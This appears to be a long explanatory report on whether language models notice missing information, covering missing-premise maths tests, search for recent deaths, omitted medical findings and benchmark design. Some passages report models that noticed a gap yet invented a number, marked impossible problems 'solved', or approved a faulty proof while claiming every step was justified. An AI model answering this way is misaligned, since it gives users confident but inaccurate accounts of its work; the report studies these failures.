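Once the information is cut, the problem no longer has exactly one answer. For example, if James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, he runs 540 metres a week. Without the length of a sprint, the total can't be worked out.

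Fan and colleagues removed one number from each of 582 school maths problems and checked by hand that nobody could still solve them. These are the results for five of their models:

| Model | Abstained, number missing | Abstained, complete problem | Average tokens, number missing | Average tokens, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 0.5% | 202 | 212 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5% | 0.5% | 103 | 156 |
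| o1, reasoning | 55.7% | 0.3% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini, reasoning | 23.7% | 1.4% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 16.5% | 0.2% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

Most of the reasoning models abstained less often than the ordinary ones, but o1 had the highest abstention rate of all 12 models on these problems, so reasoning training doesn't have to make a model worse at this. DeepSeek-R1 could also spot glaring mismatches. It abstained on 84.3% of problems that ended with a question clearly out of place, such as one about Paco's cookies that asked how many pencils "she" has.

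A training experiment by Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, suggests that the choice of training problems matters more than reasoning as such. Their score favours a model that asks for the missing fact over one that merely refuses, and gives the least credit for inventing the fact. They started with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and trained it in different ways:

| Training | Missing-premise score | Accuracy on ordinary school maths |
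|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 83.7% |
| Answerable problems only | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| About 30% of problems missing a premise | 51.7 | 91.5% |

Training that rewards only final answers, on problems that always have one, doesn't teach a model to stop. The mixed training based its rewards on the same response categories that the test uses for scoring, which probably makes the result in the last row look better than it should. This overlap doesn't affect the fall from 22.8 to 8.7.

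### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that gives James's weekly distance when the problem omits the length of a sprint may have overlooked the gap, or it may have noticed the gap and made up a number. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of doubt in the reasoning of models that then gave a definite answer. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often noticed the missing premise early but kept reasoning.

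Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the two failures separately. An LLM judge read each model's reasoning to see whether it recognised that something was missing, and the team also recorded whether the final answer abstained. In a hand check of 200 abstentions, the reasoning had identified the missing condition every time. Assuming that this always holds, their figures split the responses as follows:

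| Response to a question with missing information | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed and abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Noticed and answered anyway | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| No sign of noticing | 54.7% | 47.1% |

Judging by the answers alone, both models missed about four gaps in five. In fact, they had noticed around half of them.

Telling the models to check first whether they had all the necessary information raised abstention to 52.7% and 65.8%. Gu and colleagues also trained the models to write down whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. The trained models almost always abstained once they had noticed a gap. Training raised the share of gaps the DeepSeek model noticed from 45.3% to 88.7%, but the Qwen model noticed only 72.9%, about the same as with the simple instruction. Both models' accuracy on complete questions fell by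 four or five percentage points.

Some of the models in the bottom row may have detected the gap without writing it down. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can tell internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it.

### Newer models still vary widely

The strongest models of late 2026 can be very good at rejecting faulty questions. In October, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models on engineering problems, some of which were physically impossible, such as a steel beam carrying more than its collapse load or a disk spinning faster than its bursting speed. The prompt didn't warn that any problem might be impossible. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in the main tests, GPT-6-Astra rejected 69,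 and none of the three rejected a valid one.

The older Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beams, although it could calculate the collapse load accurately when asked. When Yang and Wang gave it new designs and asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected every impossible one, including those it accepted when it had to give a full answer. In the main set, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 accepted 61 impossible designs. In 27 of those replies, they stated or printed the violation but still marked the problem "solved". The "solved" label is a bit ambiguous for the beams, because three of the four requested quantities still had valid values. These problems contain a contradiction, which is probably easier to find than a missing fact.

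Results are much weaker when a multiple-choice question lacks the correct option. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions, each with an option to abstain, based on Arctic research papers. In one version, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one, which raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average across eight models. The largest increases were 10.8 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.1 points for OpenAI's Astra.

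Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions when the right answer was missing, but also on 63% when it was there. If Wilcox and colleagues had tested only the version without a right answer, Astra would have looked excellent. It may not have known the answers, which come from specialised papers that the models couldn't consult. A model can notice that the right answer is missing only if it knows that answer or can rule out every wrong one.

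### Recommending someone who has died

Web search gives a model access to facts it lacks, but the model still has to notice that it needs them. In an example from *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro put the Bayeux Tapestry Museum on a five-day Normandy itinerary without checking whether it was open. When the user asked about it, the same model found that the museum is closed until October 2027.

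To build the benchmark, Phukan and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database, to collect 2,078 deaths of public figures and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026. The computer scientist Tony Hoare, for example, died on 5 March. The direct question is whether he is alive. The indirect one is a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword to a book on programming languages, and a model fails if it suggests Hoare.

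All the events happened after the model's training data ended, so the model had to search to learn of them. Phukan and colleagues also kept an indirect question only if the model recommended the person in all three attempts with search switched off. So if the model leaves the person out when search is on, it is probably because it found out about the event.

These are the scores on deaths at high reasoning effort, with each company's own search tool:

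| Model | Asked directly | Not asked | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 27.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0% | 72.5% | 27.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 34.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% | 51.5 |

The median of these six was 27.5 points, though the paper's abstract calls the gap "as high as 27.5 points". For departures from office, the median was 15 points, perhaps because models treat officeholders as likely to change and so check more often.

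To see why the models failed, Phukan and colleagues gave them all the same search tool and logged every query. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least 75% of the failures on requests involving a death came without any search that could have revealed it. Yet the instructions had given the date and told the model to search before answering anything time-sensitive. At low effort, Opus 4.7 ran no search on 68% of these requests. When it ran at least two searches, it was right 79% of the time.

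Higher reasoning effort helped most models, almost entirely by getting them to search. GPT-5.4 went from 35.5% to 94.5% with the shared tool. But in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether models decline robot instructions they should not follow, more reasoning made GPT-5.4 abstain less. These results could both occur if extra reasoning mainly makes a model work harder to complete the request, which helps when a search can find the missing fact but does harm when the model should stop.

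Popular search benchmarks don't test whether a model notices what is missing. BrowseComp's questions state every condition the answer must meet, although the evidence is hard to find. BlindToChange uses evidence that is easy to find, but its questions give no hint that a search is needed. Phukan and colleagues point out that Opus 4.7 does well on the usual search benchmarks but had the largest gap on deaths with the shared tool, at both effort levels. It never searched on some requests, so its search skills didn't help there.

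The indirect scores could still be somewhat too high. A model that searches for computer scientists may find other good names and drop Hoare without learning that he has died. Asking similar questions about living people, with search on, would show how often that happens.

A single check may not be enough either if the facts change while an agent is working. In one case from *LiveGeo* (2026), a simulated city whose conditions change over time, Claude Opus 5 looked up a restaurant for a group dinner. The situation then changed, but the model's final plan still used the old details.

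Phukan and colleagues suggest telling the agent to verify every fact its answer relies on, though they haven't tested this. They expect it to take a lot of work, because the agent first has to list what it has assumed. An agent that recommends inviting Hoare, for example, assumes that he is alive without saying so. The method would also miss some problems. An agent planning a safari might confirm that a reserve is open without checking whether a drought has driven the animals away.

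### A collapsed lung that nobody asked about

In the next study, the model has all the information in front of it and the user asks about something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of medical images. Each mentions a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can kill quickly. Four models received each description with three different instructions, and two LLM judges decided whether the reply mentioned the dangerous finding:

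| Model | "Report all clinically significant findings" | "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" | Report only the nodule and nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

Shin calls the difference between the open instruction and a narrower one the "inattentional gap", after inattentional blindness in people. In the best-known experiment on inattentional blindness, many people counting basketball passes failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk past.

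The last column mostly shows obedience, since the instruction forbade the models to mention anything else. The middle column is more worrying, because a request for a detailed work-up of a nodule doesn't forbid mentioning other findings, and a doctor who made it would want to know about the collapsed lung.

Shin repeated the test on 24 of the cases with three stronger models. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, although only nine pairs of its answers were usable for the work-up comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and in 96% even when told that doing so would count as failing the task. So the omission isn't inevitable, and it may depend on how a company trains its models to weigh instructions against safety.

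A test with images gave a similar result. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asked models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything in the picture. With that instruction, it also reported an artificial object in 36% of images that had none, so some of its correct reports may have been luck.

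The study's only human judging was the author's spot checks, and its scenarios come from templates. Unlike AbsenceBench, it tests whether a reply leaves out a dangerous finding that is present in the text.

### Not looking, not detecting and not mentioning

From the outside, these failures look the same, because each time the user gets a confident answer with no warning. Telling them apart takes more than the answer:

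| Failure | Evidence that would show it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | A log with no search or opened file that could have revealed the problem | An agent suggests Tony Hoare without running a search |
| Looking but not detecting | The evidence reached the model, but neither its reasoning nor its answer takes it into account | A model reads a maths problem with a missing number and never remarks on it |
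| Detecting but not mentioning | The reasoning identifies the problem and the final answer doesn't | A model writes that a number is missing, then makes one up |

Both BlindToChange and the inattentional-gap study follow up with a more direct question. A correct answer shows that the model could have found or reported the problem, but not why it didn't the first time. GPT-4o may have registered the collapsed lung and left it out as off topic, or it may never have singled it out while writing about the nodule. The direct question can also point the model to the problem, as "Shouldn't there be salt in this?" would for a baker. OneRULER's "none" questions have the same limitation because they name the thing to look for.

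Even a full record can be hard to interpret. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that reviewed a mathematical proof with one faulty step. They had only one file to read, so failing to look wasn't the problem. Agents that approved the proof restated the faulty step correctly without saying they had changed it. They also reported that every step had a justification, when the faulty one had none. They may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version they expected, but the paper presents this only as an interpretation.

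A test for missing facts could combine these methods. The tester would give a model the recipe without salt, ask for the quantities for four loaves, and save the model's reasoning and a log of anything it looked up. Separate runs would ask whether anything is missing, and then whether the recipe contains salt. The tester would also use complete recipes to measure the false-alarm rate. If the model doesn't mention the gap while scaling the recipe but finds it when asked whether anything is missing, it has the relevant knowledge but doesn't report the gap unprompted. If it finds the gap only when the question names salt, it can't find it without being told what to look for.

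The right remedy depends on whether a fact is missing from the page or only from the model's report. Shin had a second model reread each case and look for critical findings that the first model's report had left out. It found all 24, and raised a false alert on three of 24 cases with no dangerous finding. That works well when the fact is on the page. A fact missing from the page is harder to catch because the second model has to notice the gap too, and Fox and colleagues' judges usually didn't when they were asked one open question about a whole note.

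## Which popular benchmarks test for absence

Fu and colleagues concluded from AbsenceBench that popular evaluations "do not effectively cover" absence recognition. Their evidence was that models that had scored very well on existing tests scored badly on AbsenceBench. They didn't survey the questions in those existing tests.

Their claim could mean that popular benchmarks have no questions about missing things, which anyone can check by reading the task descriptions. It could also mean that a model's score on those benchmarks poorly predicts how well it notices omissions, which takes data on many models to check. One can be true without the other. For example, a vocabulary test has no history questions, but people who do well on it will probably do well in history too.

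### Which tests count as popular

Developers advertise each new model with a handful of tests, and in 2026 many of these measured practical work. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.1 starts with Terminal-Bench-Science, according to the software company Vellum. In that test, a model plans and runs a scientific investigation. For long texts, OpenAI reports scores on MRCR, and Anthropic has reported scores on GraphWalks.

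Rankings are another guide to which benchmarks are popular. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into one score, its Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the tasks in each benchmark and how they are marked.

The best-known suite for testing long contexts is RULER. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls it the standard long-context evaluation but adds that leading models have largely saturated it, meaning that their scores are too close to the maximum to tell them apart. HELMET covers seven kinds of application. LongBench includes question answering, summarization and code completion, and its successor, LongBench v2, uses harder multiple-choice questions. Stanford's leaderboard, introduced by Mai and Attia (2025) in *HELM Long Context*, includes two RULER tasks and MRCR.

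The research institute Ai2 released StateBench in November 2026, so it is too new to be popular. It is still useful for checking where long-context testing is heading, because it tests something other than finding a sentence.

### What the tasks ask for

Here are twelve of these tests. "No" means that the design doesn't call for it, although an individual question might.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Can the right answer be "nothing"? | Does an incomplete answer lose points? | Must the model find a gap in a text? |
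|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | Finds planted facts, traces variables, counts words, answers questions | No | Yes, if there are several answers | No |
| HELMET | Seven kinds of task, from recall to summaries | No | Yes, in summaries | No |
| LongBench | Answers questions, summarises, completes code | Yes, in one set | Yes, in summaries | No |
| LongBench v2 | Picks one of four options | No | No | No |
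| MRCR | Reproduces one earlier reply | No | Yes | No |
| GraphWalks | Lists linked points in a network | In principle, if nothing links to the point | Yes | No |
| StateBench | Picks the right values from five options | No | No | No |
| AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions | No, but abstaining costs less than a wrong answer | No | No |
| GDP.pdf | Answers from a long professional document | No | Yes | No |
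| AA-Briefcase | Produces files for a business project | The agent may give up | Yes | Only if a task lacks something it needs |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of an open-source project | No | Yes | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific work in a terminal | No | Yes | No |

Judging by their content, none of these benchmarks sets out to measure whether a model can find a gap in a text, so Fu and colleagues were right about the ability they tested. For example, *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) lists RULER's 13 tasks, which are eight needle tests, one variable-tracing task, two word-counting tasks and two ordinary question-answering tasks.

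In nine of the twelve popular tests, leaving something out of an answer can lower the model's score. Such tests make up 65% of the Intelligence Index's total weight. The penalty can be severe, as in GDP.pdf, where the headline score counts an attempt only if it meets every criterion. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each, so a model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about half of its attempts.

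That is a different skill from noticing what someone else has left out, as the word-list experiments by Chen and colleagues showed.

The Index doesn't test whether models can notice omissions, but its scoring depends on models that can. In AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf and FrontierCode 2.0, which together carry 35% of the weight, an LLM judge checks at least part of the work against a rubric. Under AA-Briefcase's instructions, the judge must fail work that is missing even one required element. Fu and colleagues had this use in mind when they asked whether LLM judges are reliable.

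The risk is probably smaller than it sounds, because the rubric lists what to look for. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis gives the judge one criterion at a time. This is much like asking separate questions, the method that worked best in Fox and colleagues' test on clinical notes.

### StateBench tests for updates

The introduction to Ai2's *StateBench* (2026) uses the example of a mystery novel in which John gives Mary the knife just before a murder. A reader who missed that sentence would suspect the wrong person. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), the paper behind the benchmark, sorts such changes into four levels, which it illustrates with variables in a program:

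1. The program sets x to 4 and never changes it.
2. The program sets x to 4 and later to 2.
3. The program adds 5 to whatever x was before.
4. The program swaps the values of x and y.

Leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well on the first two levels. On the last two, their scores fell as the sequences got longer and were almost zero on the hardest problems.

This is a demanding test of reading, because at the higher levels a model that overlooks one change can get everything after it wrong. But it doesn't test for absence. If one of the swaps were deleted, the rest would still lead to a definite answer, and a model couldn't tell from the list that one was missing.

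### Tests where the right answer is "none"

Some well-known benchmarks include questions whose answers aren't in the text. The best known is SQuAD 2.0, from 2018. In the original SQuAD, from 2016, each question came with a Wikipedia paragraph, and the answer was always a phrase in that paragraph. SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions whose answers aren't in the paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote them to resemble the answerable ones, so the paragraph usually contains something that looks like an answer.

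A strong system of the time scored an F1 of 86% on the old version and 66% on the new one. Adding a "none" option lowered scores on Kim and colleagues' needle tests, which reminded them of this drop.

SQuAD 2.0 also includes many questions with answers, so a model can't score well by always abstaining. About half the questions in its development set have no answer, so a program that never answered would score around 50%. This design is better than that of many later tests.

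But models passed the human score in 2019, and developers moved on to harder tests. RULER still uses SQuAD for one of its question-answering tasks, but *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* cites the 2016 version as the source, in which every question has an answer.

LongBench, a widely used long-context suite, tested a simple form of absence before AbsenceBench came out. In Qasper, one of its datasets, the model answers questions about research papers and is instructed to write "unanswerable" if the paper doesn't contain the answer. Fu and colleagues cite LongBench among related benchmarks but don't mention this exception.

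LongMemEval tests whether a chatbot remembers long conversations with a user. Of its 500 questions, 30 ask about something the user never mentioned, and the right response is to say so. A chatbot that invented an answer to all 30 could still score 94%, so the overall score barely measures this ability. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new model, describes LongMemEval as a test of locating, combining and updating information, and doesn't mention abstention.

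AA-Omniscience, one of the nine tests in the Index, rewards abstention differently. A right answer earns points, a wrong one loses points, and "I don't know" does neither. Every question has an answer, so the test covers gaps in the model's own knowledge.

In all of these except AA-Omniscience, the question names the thing to look for, as OneRULER's "none" questions do. The paragraph in SQuAD 2.0 is complete but doesn't cover what the question asks. A model could get a perfect score on SQuAD 2.0 and LongMemEval and still overlook a missing contract clause that nobody asked it about. AbstentionBench comes closer to testing this, since some of its questions lack a detail and the model has to notice for itself that it's missing.

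### Rubrics and professional work

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health. Doctors wrote a rubric for each one. If a user describes chest pain, a rubric might give points for telling them to call an ambulance, and a reply that leaves this out doesn't get those points. The test therefore measures omissions fairly directly, but only those in the model's own replies.

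Artificial Analysis runs HealthBench outside its Index, uses GPT-4.1 as the grader, and adjusts the scores for length. Without an adjustment like this, a model could gain points by mentioning everything it could think of, much as a model can get perfect recall on AbsenceBench by copying out the whole poem.

A small part of HealthBench does involve noticing a gap. In one of its seven themes, context seeking, the user has left out something important and a good reply asks for it, as with the dog's missing weight in AbstentionBench. If a developer reports only the overall HealthBench score, readers can't tell how well the model did on context seeking.

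Some tests of agents also partly test for absence. In the business workflows of *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), an agent has to obtain missing information over several turns, and automatic checks reject missing, wrong or extra effects. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single attempts, but the pass rate doesn't show whether an agent that failed forgot to ask for something or made a different mistake.

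The most promising exception is Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work that gives agents 50 assignments with 1,789 files. The agents must identify issues the client may have overlooked, and for an accountant that often means noticing that a document or a deduction is missing. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed only 10.8% of its attempts. But each attempt is graded on a whole assignment, so the low score can't be attributed to a failure to notice missing items without a breakdown by type of error.

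AA-Briefcase could be another exception. Its instructions let an agent give up if it concludes that the task is impossible, "for example because required inputs are missing". The published description doesn't mention any tasks that lack a required input. If none do, the option tests only whether an agent gives up by mistake.

### Do popular scores predict absence scores?

Fu and colleagues write that the ability to reason about what is present "does not appear to tightly correlate" with the ability to identify what is absent. They don't report a correlation, and their results don't include the scores needed to calculate one.

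They compare AbsenceBench mainly with the needle test, where the comparison can't work. The correlation between two sets of scores, $x$ and $y$, is

$$r = \frac{\text{cov}(x, y)}{s_x \, s_y}$$

where $s_x$ and $s_y$ measure how widely each set is spread. If every model scores 100% on the needle test, $s_x$ is zero and there is no correlation to calculate. If the scores range from 99% to 100%, the result mostly reflects chance. Perfect needle scores do show that the needle test can't predict which model will be better at AbsenceBench. They don't show that finding text and noticing omissions are unrelated, just as a maths exam that everyone passed wouldn't show that maths has nothing to do with physics.

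Saturation extends beyond needle tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

What the AbsenceBench results do allow is a comparison of its three tasks with one another. These are the correlations across the 16 results, calculated from the published F1 scores:

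| Tasks | All 16 results | Without Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry and numbers | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Numbers and pull requests | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Poetry and pull requests | 0.52 | 0.37 |

A model that is good at finding missing lines of poetry is very likely to be good at finding missing numbers. The correlation with the pull requests is much weaker, at an estimated 0.52, and a good part of it comes from one old model that did badly at everything. With so few results, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.8.

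So scores on one absence task don't always predict scores on another, even within the same benchmark. This weakens the argument that a popular benchmark doesn't test for absence if it correlates poorly with the pull-request scores. The correlation might be low because the pull-request task measures something else, such as how many extra lines a model lists, or because its answer key contains errors.

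The results give mixed hints about the broader question. Some surprises in the ranking support Fu and colleagues. Qwen3-235B is newer and larger than Qwen2.5-72B and reasons before it answers, yet it averaged 23.1 against the older model's 30.4. But GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.1-mini on all three tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet did far better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the poems in the later rerun. General progress seems to have improved scores on the simpler kinds of absence, even though no popular benchmark tested for absence.

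Models that are good at retrieval can also be weak at other tasks. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on texts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and found that even the strongest had much more trouble keeping track of changes and learning patterns than recalling facts. In BlindToChange, a model with good scores on search benchmarks often failed to realise that it needed to search. Needle scores probably don't predict how well a model notices omissions either, but nobody has published figures on this.

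It would be fairly easy to run 30 or 40 models of varying strength on a few unsaturated popular benchmarks, a clinical-omission test and AbsenceBench. If a general score such as the Intelligence Index closely predicted the absence scores, developers could reasonably argue that they don't need a separate test. Even then, an individual model might be an exception, which would matter to a clinic choosing a model to check its notes.

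### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A dictated spelling test has poor construct validity for a child who is hard of hearing, because a low score may reflect the child's hearing rather than their spelling.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks define the ability they test, choose tasks to represent it and score the answers. Any of these weaknesses can mean that a score doesn't support the claim someone bases on it.

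The needle test illustrates the second weakness. It tests whether a model can find a sentence, which is only one part of the "long-context understanding" that people often infer from a high score.

AbsenceBench has a milder form of the same problem. Its name suggests a general ability, but its tasks cover only surface omissions. Citing a score of 98 on the poems as evidence that a model can "tell what's missing" would be much the same mistake as relying on needle scores.

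Even the format of a question can matter more than the ability it tests. StateBench presents each problem in six formats, so this is easy to check. Foma (2026), an AI agent with a blog, gave three small public models 76 of the easiest problems, which require only recalling the first value of each variable. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | In the style of RULER | As edits to a spreadsheet |
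|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 85% | 25% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 97% | 42% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 88% |

The problems were the same in both formats, and the RULER versions were longer. The smallest model solved 47 problems in the RULER format that it got wrong as spreadsheet edits, and the reverse happened only once. Someone who saw only the spreadsheet scores would conclude that the model can't remember a value.

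All three models are tiny, and the gap was much smaller for the strongest one. The gap is still a reason for caution about tests of absence, because they usually use a single format. AbsenceBench's poetry scores also depended on the wording of the prompt.

### What a good absence test needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can check service contracts. They start with a few hundred complete contracts and make several versions of each:

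| Version | What the model sees | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A contract with nothing removed, with or without an identical original | How often it raises a false alarm |
| Deletion | The original and a copy with one clause removed | Whether it finds a gap by comparison |
| Addition | The original and a copy with one clause added | Whether omissions are harder than additions |
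| Inferred gap | Only the copy with the clause removed | Whether it can work out what is missing |

AbsenceBench has hardly any documents with nothing missing, and this is its easiest fault to fix. The tester needs to check that the supposedly complete contracts have nothing missing, because Fox and colleagues found discrepancies in all the clinicians' notes they audited. The test also needs many complete contracts to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. If a model wrongly flags 5 of 100, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. If it wrongly flags 20 of 400, the range narrows to between 3% and 8%.

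The tester should then report detection and false alarms separately for single documents, as Fox and colleagues did.

An added clause should come from a similar contract and be about as long as the deleted one, so that it doesn't stand out the way the Harry Potter lines did in AbsenceBench. The tester should also vary which text comes first and avoid telling the model what the added clause is about.

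Gaps that a reader can infer are the hardest to produce, because the tester has to be sure that something is missing. People can disagree, for example, about whether a contract needs a clause on late payment. One solution is to remove something that the rest of the text refers to. A contract that says the fees are in Schedule 2 but has no Schedule 2 is clearly incomplete. After deleting a clause, though, the tester would have to renumber everything after it, or the model could find the gap by counting, as it can with some of AbsenceBench's number sequences.

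Noticing a missing schedule takes no legal knowledge, so the test should also include omissions that require it, such as a contract with no termination clause. Several lawyers should agree on what is missing from these contracts before any model sees them. The tester should publish how often the lawyers agreed and report scores on these contracts separately from scores on missing schedules.

Each question should come in more than one format, and some runs should give the model an ordinary task, such as summarising a contract, without mentioning that anything might be missing. Runs with a code tool should be scored separately.

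Developers could get some of this information by modifying existing benchmarks. In MRCR, a tester could ask for the ninth poem about an animal when the conversation contains only eight, and compare the result with questions about the eighth. AA-Briefcase already lets an agent give up, so a tester could delete a file the agent needs from some of the projects and count how often it gives up or reports the problem, using the untouched projects as controls.
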